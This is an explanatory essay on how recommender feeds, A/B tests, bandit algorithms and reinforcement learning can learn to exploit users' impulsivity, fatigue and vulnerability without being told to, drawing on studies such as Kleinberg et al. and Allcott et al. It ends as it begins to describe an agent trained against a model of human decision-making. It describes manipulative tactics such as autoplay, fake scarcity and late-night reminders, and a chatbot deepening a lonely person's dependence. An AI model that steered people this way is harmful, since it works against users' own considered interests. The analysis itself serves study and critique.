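# Algorithms that exploit human weaknesses without being programmed to

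## What exploitation without a programmed instruction means

Unprogrammed exploitation occurs when a computer system learns to increase a measure such as clicks, sales or viewing time by taking advantage of people's weaknesses, although nobody instructed it to exploit them. It can arise wherever a company trains software on human reactions, including in video and social media feeds, online advertising, web shops and chatbots. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all written about it, often using different words for the same thing.

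### How a video feed chooses

A video app with millions of videos and room on the screen for one uses a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders the items each person sees. *Vulnerable by Design*, by Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, describes how these systems match people with items based on earlier interactions, whether explicit (a rating) or implicit (the viewer kept watching). One of the two most common techniques, collaborative filtering, uses similarities between users. If people with a similar history finished a certain video, the system recommends it, without needing a description of the video's content or of the viewer.

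Engagement is the behaviour that the app records, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. The company would presumably like its viewers to be satisfied, but the app doesn't record satisfaction directly. It does record minutes watched, which can serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually value. Once engineers set the system to increase minutes watched, the proxy becomes the system's objective, the quantity that its training pushes upward.

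Optimisation is any repeated process that tries alternatives and keeps those that score higher on the objective. A video app might start the next video after three seconds for half its users and after eight seconds for the rest, then keep whichever delay led to more minutes of viewing. No step in that process records why one delay led to more viewing than the other. If the three-second delay wins, viewers may have liked the shorter wait, or they may have been too tired to stop the next video in time. Viewers' considered preference, meaning what they want on reflection, affects the result only to the extent that it changes how long they watch.

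### Who is vulnerable, and when

A vulnerability is a trait, condition or situation that makes a person's behaviour easier to steer against their own interest. Traditional consumer protection has paid most attention to lasting traits. *The Perfect Match?* (2025), a study of EU consumer and data protection law, cites a 2013 opinion in which the European Consumer Consultative Group named age, disability and income as the "personal dimension" of vulnerability. Education seems to belong on the list too. *SusBench* (2025) summarises experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who found that less well-educated people were more susceptible to dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead users into choices against their interests.

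Some people are easy to steer only for a while, such as when they are grieving, tired or in a manic episode that leads a normally careful person to spend without restraint. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, point out that someone who is not vulnerable in January may be vulnerable by March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or a lost job. The legal scholar Ryan Calo feared that companies would learn to detect such moments. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) illustrates his worry with the example of a firm that shows people advertisements when they are tired. Calo was warning about the future, so his argument is not evidence that any particular firm had done this.

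Weakness can also come from a situation that anyone could be in. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke imagined the captain of a ship in distress who must pay 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Even a rich, rested and experienced captain would need the anchor. The design of an online service can put its users in a similar position. Nyhan and colleagues argue that recommender systems can make any user vulnerable, and they object that European and British legislation defines vulnerable users mainly by personal characteristics. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, offers a more generous reading of that law, in which "vulnerable positions" depend on context and on a user's dependence on the service.

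The three forms overlap in real people. Xu and colleagues ask which category should govern when a user is seventy-eight, lives alone, has heart failure and is mourning a spouse. Following the bioethicist Florencia Luna, they answer that vulnerability should be thought of in layers that come and go. They also borrow a term from the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds, who call a vulnerability *pathogenic* when an attempt to help creates it or makes it worse. A chatbot that comforts a lonely person and thereby deepens their dependence would be an example.

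A regulator who wants to protect vulnerable people by category has to list the categories, and Xu and colleagues are right that the list is endless. A learning system can exploit vulnerable people without such a list, because it only needs to detect behavior that resembles that of earlier customers who kept buying. A man on the third night of a manic episode may not be recorded as a member of any protected group, but his purchases at four in the morning can still fit that pattern.

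### Exploitation, and the keen cook

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as using another person's vulnerability for one's own benefit. It adds that this is not always wrong, since nobody condemns a chess player for attacking a weak defence. Philosophers object to unfair advantage, and most agree that the exploiter must gain at the other party's expense. As a working definition, then, a system with an objective exploits a person when it uses their vulnerability to do better on that objective, at their expense.

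A feed can be closely personalised and profitable without being exploitative. For example, a woman who loves cooking watches recipe videos, is shown more of them, and spends more time watching. The company gains, but her love of cooking does not make her easy to steer against her own interest, and she loses nothing she would want back. If a friend asked her about it later, she would say she likes her feed as it is.

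Small changes to the example can change whether it counts as exploitation. At one in the morning, the same woman is exhausted and would rather be asleep, but the clips are now shorter and start automatically, and she watches for two more hours. The videos are still about food, but now she keeps watching because she is tired, and she loses sleep. If a lonely widower's feed shows him a local choir, which he joins and enjoys, he clicked because he was lonely, but he is better off for it. A recipe that ruins a dinner party does harm, but not through a vulnerability. The content alone therefore can't determine whether a recommendation is exploitative. Nyhan and colleagues give the example of dieting videos, which may be harmless to many viewers but hurt a person with an eating disorder who sees too many of them.

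Whether the person ends up worse off is the hardest part of the definition to pin down, because the answer depends on what one compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays 1,000 dollars for a bottle of water. She is better off than with no sale, since she is alive, but worse off than with a fair sale. Similarly, an isolated person can be better off with a feed than without it, but worse off than with a feed that let him stop when he meant to. If only the first comparison counted, no service with some value to its users could be called exploitative, which seems wrong. But the second requires someone to say what a fair feed would look like, and philosophers disagree about what makes even a simple exchange fair. The choice of comparison also affects which evidence is relevant. An experiment that takes the app away from people addresses the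 first comparison, while one that gives them a differently ranked feed comes closer to the second.

Nothing above mentions a plan to exploit anyone. The encyclopedia describes a period when American schools gained highly qualified teachers because law and medicine shut women out, and says society may have exploited those women without intending to. It leaves open whether a person can exploit someone by mistake. Steiner (2017) argues in *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* that exploitative acts need not be intentional.

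### Software that earns its reward from what people do

Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman proposed a general model of these interactions in 2018. They use "intelligent software agent" to mean a program that has a model of its surroundings, uses it to choose actions in pursuit of a goal, and revises the model as results come in. In the cases that interest them, the surroundings include a person, and the program earns its reward only if that person does something, such as click, buy or keep playing.

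The process runs in a loop. The agent acts, for instance by recommending a video. The user responds, and the response does two jobs at once: it fixes the reward and it supplies information about the user. The agent updates its estimates and acts again. In the idealised version it picks the action with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′),

where s is the present state (this viewer, at this hour), a is a possible recommendation, s′ is something that might happen next, P is the estimated probability that it will, and U is what it is worth to the agent. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that a recipe has a 50 per cent chance of holding the viewer for eight minutes, and that a clip of two celebrities quarrelling has a 30 per cent chance of setting off half an hour of watching. The expected values are four minutes and nine, so the agent recommends the quarrel.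 The viewer has a utility function too, and by her own lights the recipe may be worth far more. Burr and his co-authors call the interaction cooperative where the two functions agree, and see an element of competition to the degree that they do not.

Working systems seldom do the full calculation. They learn rules of thumb that connect a situation with a likely reward. People also rely on rules of thumb, such as accepting the default, following the crowd and clicking on what alarms them. Designers choose the agent's objective, but its methods can come from deliberate design, an A/B test (an experiment that shows two versions to randomly chosen users and keeps the better scorer) or machine learning. In all of these cases, the three authors note, the design process may stumble on a highly effective shortcut and then exploit it, or refine it through further trials. Engineers use "exploit" here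 to mean continuing to use what works. It becomes exploitation in the moral sense when the shortcut works because of a person's vulnerability and harms that person. An agent that observes only behaviour cannot tell which kind of shortcut it has learned.

They also sort the ways an agent can influence a user into coercion, deception and persuasion. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, as with a promotional video that nobody can skip. Deception misrepresents what an option will bring; their examples are clickbait and fake virus warnings. Persuasion covers everything else, and they divide it into trading and nudging. In trading, the agent offers something that serves both sides, such as the recipes for the keen cook. Nudging works through the user's biases and mental shortcuts without restricting the choice, changing the incentives much or misrepresenting anything, and it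 may or may not leave the user better off.

This scheme has no separate category for exploitation. Much of what a feed could do to a tired or lonely person would count as nudging against that person's interest, but a lie that works best on desperate people is both exploitation and deception. The model is also a conceptual analysis. It shows that a system could come to exploit people without malice or any understanding of psychology, but how often this happens has to be measured.

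### Who wrote the tactic, and who knew

Plenty of online exploitation uses tricks that people programmed, not ones that software discovered. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which reports on a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, takes the idea of a dark pattern from Harry Brignull, who meant tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things unintentionally. Dickinson (2026), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, describes a typical one. A site detects which item a shopper is looking at and announces a limited-time sale on it, though the item is always available at that price. A fake countdown timer, which a person chose and programmed, adds pressure, sometimes along with a fake count of the remaining stock.

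Now suppose that an app's software tries sending reminders at every hour of the day and settles on half past midnight, a time nobody specified, because reminders sent then bring back the most users. An analyst finds that almost all of these users had set themselves a daily time limit and were struggling to keep it. She reports this to her managers, who leave the reminder in place even though they now know whom it affects.

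In another company, the same software settles on the same hour for its reminders, and no one examines why that hour works. The staff can see that the reminders are performing well, but they don't know that the gain comes from people whose self-control is failing. In this case, the system found the tactic and nobody knew. Knowing about the tactic means being aware that the reminders work through a vulnerability and leave the person worse off, not just that they work.

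Even someone who writes a tactic by hand may not understand it. For *Hell is Paved with Good Intentions* (2024), Mildner, Inkoom and colleagues held four focus groups with fifteen researchers in psychology and dark patterns, and concluded that designers play on cognitive biases both consciously and unconsciously. "How dark is a dark pattern if it's just accidental?" one participant wondered. Another noted that regulations such as the EU's data protection law do not require intent. These are the opinions of a small group of academics recruited through the organisers' own contacts, not observations of designers at work, but they are a reason not to assume that designers understand the tactics they write.

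Many documented cases mix these elements. Fraudsters write a scam by hand, while software may work out who is likely to fall for it, as with the scam advertisements on Meta's platforms. A case can also change over time. If a company learns from its own study what its system has found and changes nothing, it is knowingly keeping the result from then on. Classifying a case therefore requires establishing who devised the tactic, who or what picked the targets, and who knew of the harm and when. Outsiders can sometimes answer part of this by experiment, for instance by opening test accounts and recording what a feed shows them. Establishing what the staff knew usually takes internal documents or testimony.

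## Why clicks and viewing time record impulse more than judgement

### From a log to a score

Each time a video app shows someone a clip, it logs the account, the clip, the time and what the person did next, such as letting it play for forty seconds, liking it or scrolling past. Some of these actions take thought and others take almost none.

Engineers train a ranking model on this log. For every past showing, the model receives a description of the viewer, the clip and the moment, and it outputs a probability for each action the viewer might take. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match what people did, so that of a thousand showings with a predicted 30 per cent chance of a like, about three hundred ended in one. To rank new clips, the app multiplies each predicted probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

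score = Σ wₖ × P(actionₖ | viewer, clip, moment).

This is a version of the expected-utility calculation in Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's model, with the company's weights as the utilities.

At least two large platforms rank in roughly this way. The New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document that TikTok had written for its employees. Gizmodo reprinted the document's formula, which the document itself calls highly simplified:

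P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play).

The Times did not define the terms, but *What Makes TikTok Tick* interprets P and E as predictions and V as the value the company puts on each action. xAI likewise describes a post's final score on the social network X as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. Mintlify's documentation of X's code adds that some actions, such as blocking an author or reporting a post, have negative weights. Reporting a post takes some deliberation, so the score reflects a little considered judgement, though people presumably report far fewer posts than they scroll through.

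A feed's ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each signal. In an invented example, a like counts for 5 points, a comment for 10 and each minute of viewing for 1. A piano lesson has a 10 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of a minute and a half, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 1.5 = 2.1. A string of pranks has a 4 per cent chance of a like, a 2 per cent chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of three minutes, so it scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.4. The pranks rank above the lesson, although viewers are more than twice as likely to like the lesson.

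According to Smith, the TikTok document lists "user value" and "long-term user value" among the algorithm's four main goals. The formula contains only actions that stand in for them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a general fault of machine learning about people, since recommender systems predict clicks but are meant to identify preferences. More data and a larger model won't fix it, because even perfect predictions of clicks wouldn't necessarily identify what people prefer.

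### A model with two selves

Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of online feeds. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. Greed therefore plays no part in what goes wrong in the model.

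Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After every item, the impulsive self reacts first, and if the item appealed to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the user's welfare by what the reflective self wants.

An example with invented numbers shows how a feed can get more engagement and still leave the viewer worse off. Suppose a person watches until her impulse to continue lapses, and after each item the impulse persists with probability p. She then watches 1/(1 − p) items on average. On Feed A, p is 0.9, so she watches an average of ten items, each worth −0.1 to her on reflection. On Feed B, p is 0.5, so she watches an average of two, each worth +1. Feed A would win an A/B test on session length, even though its average total value to her is −1, compared with +2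 for Feed B.

In the full model, however, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it foresees how the session will go, so it would never open Feed A. Such a feed could keep only people who misjudge it beforehand or who open the app for another reason, such as a message from a friend. The full model is more interesting because it also covers feeds that are worth opening.

It divides a session into two phases. At first the user is getting what she came for. Each item is worth v̄ to her on average, minus W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she still wants more with probability q, which the model calls span, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then she has had enough, but her impulsive self may carry her on. The probability p that it does so after any given item is what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, and it adds p/(1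 − p) items on average. Those extra items give her nothing and still cost W each. Altogether:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness raises the number of items watched and lowers the net value. If the net value would be negative, she stays away.

The table shows this calculation for W = 1 and q = 0.5. In the third column, every item is worth 3, however moreish it is. In the last column, more moreish items are worth more, at 3 + 2p.

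| Moreishness p | Items watched in a session | Net value, quality fixed | Net value, quality rising with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.88 | 9.3 | (she stays away) | 0.2 |

If engineers make the feed more moreish without changing its quality, sessions lengthen from two items to six while their value to the user falls from 4 to 0. Another step makes her quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest is why some of the heaviest users of a platform suddenly delete their accounts. But a feed can also reach six items per session by holding her real interest for longer. With no moreishness and q = 5/6, she again watches six items, but the session is worth 12 to her. Engineers therefore can't tell the two feeds apart by session length alone.

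The last column is probably closer to real life, since many things that are hard to put down are also good. Up to p = 0.5, value rises with session length, so an engineer who compared viewing time with user satisfaction at that stage would find it a fair proxy. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but their value falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A large video library makes the problem worse, because some of its millions of clips will hold people's attention for reasons unrelated to their worth, and a system that searches for the longest viewing time will tend to find them.

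Viewing time can also overstate value for reasons other than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it either is more moreish or has a longer span with less value per item. They illustrate the longer span with a series of instructional videos where a single short one would have been enough. Someone who watches the whole series to learn how to fix a tap has no trouble with self-control, but her viewing time still overstates what she got from it.

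### What models learn from hurried choices

If people act against their judgement mainly when they don't stop to think, an algorithm trained on quick choices should reproduce more behaviour that they would not endorse. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* with one such behaviour, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. In their model, a person's chance of clicking on an item depends on its value to her. That value is multiplied by (1 − b) if the item comes from someone outside her group, and b is larger when she chooses quickly.

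Researchers asked 981 people online to pick four films out of 42. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. They told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock that displayed milliseconds. They told the rest that they had fifteen minutes and that this was plenty. Participants with fifteen minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if its recommender belonged to their own group, a gap that was only marginally significant. Among those with five minutes, the gap was 3.1 points, which means they chose films recommended by their own group at a rate 18 per cent higher than films recommended by others.

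Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, while the other placed them about one position higher.

A repeat with 753 white men gave a less clear result. Their choices showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was if anything smaller under time pressure (0.5 points against 0.8). Yet the algorithms trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 positions for hurried choices and 1.9 for unhurried ones. The researchers explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can make a small bias easier to detect and larger in the ranking. That may be right, but an algorithm will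 also pick up a difference that arose by chance in its training data, so this repeat is weaker evidence than the original experiment.

To see whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory, the team compared two algorithms on Facebook. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people mostly scroll through without much thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and in a survey of 300 users, people reported deciding about these suggestions more carefully. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and looked at the first 60 items in their feed, rating those posted by people from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). At equal ratings, Facebook placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher than posts by other friends. The team detected no such difference in friend suggestions, which 436 of the participants went through. In a smaller study of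 Hindus and Muslims, with 200 users in India, there was a gap of 1.11 positions in News Feed and again no detectable gap in friend suggestions.

A smaller American group also reviewed their latest reactions and comments. Own-group posts made up 44.7 per cent of the ten posts that participants most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9 per cent of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. On this measure, Facebook's ranking fell between people's stated preferences and their behaviour.

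The participants may have hidden their prejudices, but none of the fifty whom the researchers asked had guessed that the study was about race. A more serious difficulty is that the two Facebook algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices they learn from, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings also differed, because participants rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, which is not the same as wanting to see a post. The audit shows a gap on a real platform but doesn't isolate the effect of haste, while the film experiment isolates that effect only outside a real platform. This bias also isn't exploitation of the user, since much of the harm is to friends whose posts she doesn't see.

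### The minutes people would not have chosen

Lost time harms the user herself, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) estimated in *Digital Addiction* how much of it comes from failures of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as habit formation, where use today increases the wish to use tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They designed a separate treatment to measure each.

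To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the following three weeks and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To test self-control, the researchers gave another random group the option to set daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up 4.20 dollars to keep the limits for three more weeks.

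Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model in which each extra hour of use also strengthens the habit. They concluded that without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 per cent. This is the study's best-known figure, but unlike the measured 22 minutes, it also depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how quickly habits fade. The participants had volunteered, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than a button in a settings menu would be. However, weighting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate.

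The effect also varies widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13 per cent. They also note that short-form video has grown dramatically since the data were collected, so the figures may not fit today's apps.

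These results don't isolate the effect of ranking, because people can also overuse a web browser. But if the model is right, nearly a third of the minutes spent on these apps are ones people would not have chosen in advance, and training data based on viewing time doesn't separate those minutes from the rest. The people with the worst self-control problems also contribute many minutes each, so a system trained on total viewing time learns disproportionately from them.

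### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists traditionally infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Defenders of ranking by engagement can use the same reasoning. They can argue that choices are better evidence of what people want than statements are, since many people who say they want documentaries spend their evenings on celebrity gossip. On this view, a company that overrode its users' choices would be replacing their taste with its own.

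The defence is sometimes correct. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, if there is no moreishness and every item is worth the same, a longer session always means a happier user. They also prove that small departures from these conditions do limited harm. Suppose that no item has a moreishness above 0.1, that all items are worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and that the best possible feed would hold the user for two items. By their formula, the most engaging feed then reduces her benefit by at most about 0.75, out of a total of roughly 4. If moreishness can reach 0.8, the same formula allows a loss of more than 12, so it guarantees nothing. The defence therefore applies better to a feed of piano lessons than to an endless run of short clips.

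Behaviour is also decent evidence about whether an app is worth having. Opening an app is usually more deliberate than watching the next clip, and people who come back every day probably get something out of it. About 42 per cent of the participants in the phone experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues put Americans' loss from self-control problems at roughly 20 billion dollars a year, but cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between 50 billion and more than 300 billion dollars a year to their users. They point out that overuse does not imply that social media harms people overall.

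But this compares a feed with no feed, whereas a ranking system chooses between one feed and another. The participants who were willing to pay to limit their own access to an app also made a choice, which reveals a preference for using it less. Anyone who treats choices as evidence of preference has to count this one too, but a log of clicks and minutes leaves it out.

Agan and colleagues concede that there is no definitive way to know a person's true preferences, and some of what people say they want is surely wishful. But that doesn't seem to be a reason to favour impulse over judgement. When people choose in advance, with money at stake, and keep to the choice for weeks, their judgement seems at least as good a guide to what they want as their next swipe.

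### What it takes to retrain a feed

A defender could also reply that users who dislike what they see can skip it, and the algorithm will learn. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out what that would require of users. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm uses each response to infer what kind of user this is, and recommends whatever should produce the most engagement.

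One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that choosing the singer keeps her listening for ten tracks and choosing calm music for five. The platform then gains more from the singer unless she refuses those songs more than half the time. Refusing them means giving up music she enjoys. Suppose also that she values calm music at 10 and the singer at 8.

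Whether the refusals pay off depends on how far ahead she plans. If most other users' tastes push the algorithm towards the singer, Shirali finds that refusing is worthwhile only if her horizon, counted in recommendations, exceeds

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5.

A woman with a shorter planning horizon than this accepts every song, and her losses grow for as long as she uses the service. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, she would need a horizon of twenty. The closer the tempting item is in value to the one she prefers, the further ahead she has to plan to get rid of it, although she loses less each time she gives in.

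A button for signalling disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. With it, she can show the algorithm what kind of user she is while refusing fewer songs. If each press reduces her payoff by 1, the required horizon in this example falls from 5 to 3.5.

Shirali's theorem assumes that users know exactly what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how every kind of user behaves. Real users have to guess what an item is worth, which should make it harder for them to steer the algorithm. People also plan ahead badly when they are exhausted or in a manic episode, so those who most need to retrain their feed may be the least able to.

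## How trial and error finds human weak points

The software behind a feed can steer people without a theory of psychology, by trying alternatives and tracking what people do. Companies mostly do this with A/B tests, bandit algorithms or reinforcement learning.

### Two messages in a shop

Suppose an online shop tests the messages "In stock" and "Only two left at this price" on the page where customers decide whether to buy a coat. Software shows each message to 10,000 visitors chosen at random. This makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways the shop knows nothing about, such as how many people are tired or short of money. If one group then buys more coats, the cause is either the message or chance.

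The plain message leads to 400 purchases and the scarcity message to 520. To judge whether this could be luck, an analyst divides the difference between the two purchase rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce:

(0.052 − 0.040) / √(0.040 × 0.960 / 10,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 10,000) ≈ 4.05.

If the messages worked equally well, a gap this large would appear in about one test in 20,000. The shop therefore shows everyone the scarcity message.

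Now suppose that 10 per cent of the first group's buyers come to regret the purchase, and 40 per cent of the second group's.

| | Plain message | Scarcity message |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 400 | 520 |
| Buyers who regret it | 40 | 208 |
| Satisfied buyers | 360 | 312 |

The winning message produced 120 more sales but 48 fewer satisfied customers. The statistics are sound, but the data don't record regret, so a test on a million visitors would only make the shop more certain that scarcity increases sales.

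Some disappointed buyers might return their coats, which would show up in the shop's accounts later. But even if the shop subtracted returns from sales, the scarcity message would still come out ahead unless more than 71 per cent of the disappointed buyers in each group returned their coats. If half of them did, it would lead by 416 sales to 380.

Credit Karma, an American company that recommends credit cards, ran a similar comparison on real customers, according to a complaint by the FTC (2022), the US consumer protection agency. People were more likely to click on offers with the word "preapproved" than on offers that described their odds of approval as "excellent". Yet for many of the "preapproved" offers, almost a third of applicants did not get the card, and in many cases applying lowered their credit score. Click rates don't measure these rejections, which happen after the click. But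 the company's training materials for customer service staff listed complaints from rejected applicants as a common issue.

Credit Karma settled these allegations by accepting an order to pay 3 million dollars and stop making such claims. The FTC sent more than 2.5 million dollars to consumers in October 2024. The FTC says people at the company wrote the claim knowing that it gave customers false certainty, so people, rather than an algorithm, devised the tactic, and the test showed them how well it worked.

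### Manipulative designs that nobody planned

Testing can also produce a manipulative design when nobody set out to make one. Suppose a search company tests different sizes for the word "Sponsored" next to its advertisements. Advertisements with a smaller label will probably get more clicks, because some people will mistake them for ordinary results. A designer who looks only at the click rate will adopt the smaller label, and may later test an even smaller one. After a few rounds the advertisements are effectively disguised, although each step looked like a modest improvement. Google once restyled its labels so that advertisements were hard to tell from search results, and withdrew the design after a public backlash.

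When designers do start from psychology, they can use testing to settle the details. They know that deadlines make people hurry, but no theory predicts how long a fake countdown should be to make shoppers feel urgency and not panic. A shop can try five, ten and fifteen minutes and keep whichever sells most.

A company can guard against some of this by also measuring slower effects, such as how many users remain after six months. That would reveal a design that drives people away, but it would be less useful against one that harms people and keeps them coming back, which is more worrying for anyone with a self-control problem.

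### Bandit algorithms

An A/B test shows half the visitors the weaker message until the test ends, so the shop loses sales. A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by shifting traffic towards the better-scoring option while it is still testing. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to divide her coins between trying each one and playing the one that has paid best so far.

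A common version, called Thompson sampling, shows each message with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that it is the best one. Suppose the shop has shown each message to 1,000 people, and the plain message led to 40 purchases and the scarcity message to 52. The gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. But if the algorithm started with no information about either message, it now calculates a roughly 90 per cent chance that the scarcity message is better, and shows it to about nine of the next ten visitors. Each purchase changes the probabilities a little, and if the scarcity message keeps selling better, the plain one gradually disappears.

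A bandit is more efficient for the shop than an A/B test, but it is worse for the customers in this example, because more of them get the message they are likely to regret, and they get it earlier. The shop also loses a chance to reflect. Somebody reads the result of an A/B test before deciding what to do, whereas a bandit can run for months without anyone making such a decision.

Bandit algorithms can handle more options than a person would want to look through. Ten subject lines, ten pictures and ten sending times make 1,000 possible emails. The algorithm's search may find a winning combination that the marketing team never considered, even though the team wrote every subject line and chose every picture.

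### Reinforcement learning

The bandit in the shop judges each message by its immediate result. With reinforcement learning, software can also learn sequences in which an early step pays off only later. It goes through the same loop of state, action and reward as the agents in Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman's model. One widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the software takes action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

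new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. Many versions also give later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones.

Suppose the shop's app can greet new customers with a bargain that loses the shop one dollar. Customers who accept it tend to come back, and the app has already learned that returning customers bring in four dollars on average. With α = 0.5 and an initial estimate of zero for the bargain's value, the first bargain raises the estimate to 0.5 × (−1 + 4) = 1.5. The second raises it to 2.25, and after many more it settles at 3. If asking the full price at once earns only one dollar, the app learns to open with the bargain, even though it loses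 money on that step.

Shopkeepers have long known this trick and can explain why it works. The app finds it through subtraction and multiplication, with no record of why customers come back. To learn that the bargain is profitable, the app must sometimes try actions that its current estimates rate as worse, so it has to experiment on its customers for as long as it keeps learning. The customers may also change over many steps.

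### Negative headlines at Upworthy

Companies rarely publish their tests, but there is an archive of headline tests from Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for each story, then picked the most promising ones to test on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used this archive to find out which words attract clicks. After filtering, their data covered 12,448 tests, with an average of about four headlines each, and more than 205 million views.

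The researchers used a dictionary that classifies words such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful" as negative and words such as "love" and "beautiful" as positive. They compared headlines only with others for the same story, so bad news could not get more clicks merely by being more important. Although the site presented itself as a source of positive news, each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These changes are proportional, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39 per cent of viewers to about 1.42 per cent.

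No editor could have noticed an effect this small in a single test. On average, about 3,800 people saw each headline, and at that sample size one negative word shifts the result by only about an eighth of a standard error. But a rough calculation suggests that the more negative of two otherwise identical headlines will win about 55 tests in 100 instead of 50. A newsroom that always keeps the winner would therefore drift towards negative wording, even if each decision looked like noise and nobody had a view on negativity.

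The editors might have gone wrong if they had relied on a theory. Robertson and colleagues had predicted from earlier psychological work that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks. Sadness did, but fear reduced them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share in public than when they decide what to read in private.

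Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, reported that 22 per cent of its tests may not have assigned headlines properly at random, probably because a temporary storage system served everyone the same headline for a while before moving on to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. Upworthy also randomised whole headlines, not single words, so a headline with a negative word may also be more specific or more surprising than its rivals. Controlling for length and complexity removes only some of these differences.

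A pull towards bad news is a plausible weak point, and tests of this kind will favour headlines that appeal to it. It is harder to say whether Upworthy exploited its readers, partly because paying attention to threats is often sensible. The archive contains only totals for each headline, so it can't show who clicked or whether they were glad they did, and Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt.

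### An agent trained against a model of people

Upworthy's tests could choose only among headlines its editors had thought of. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had software work out the tactics itself.

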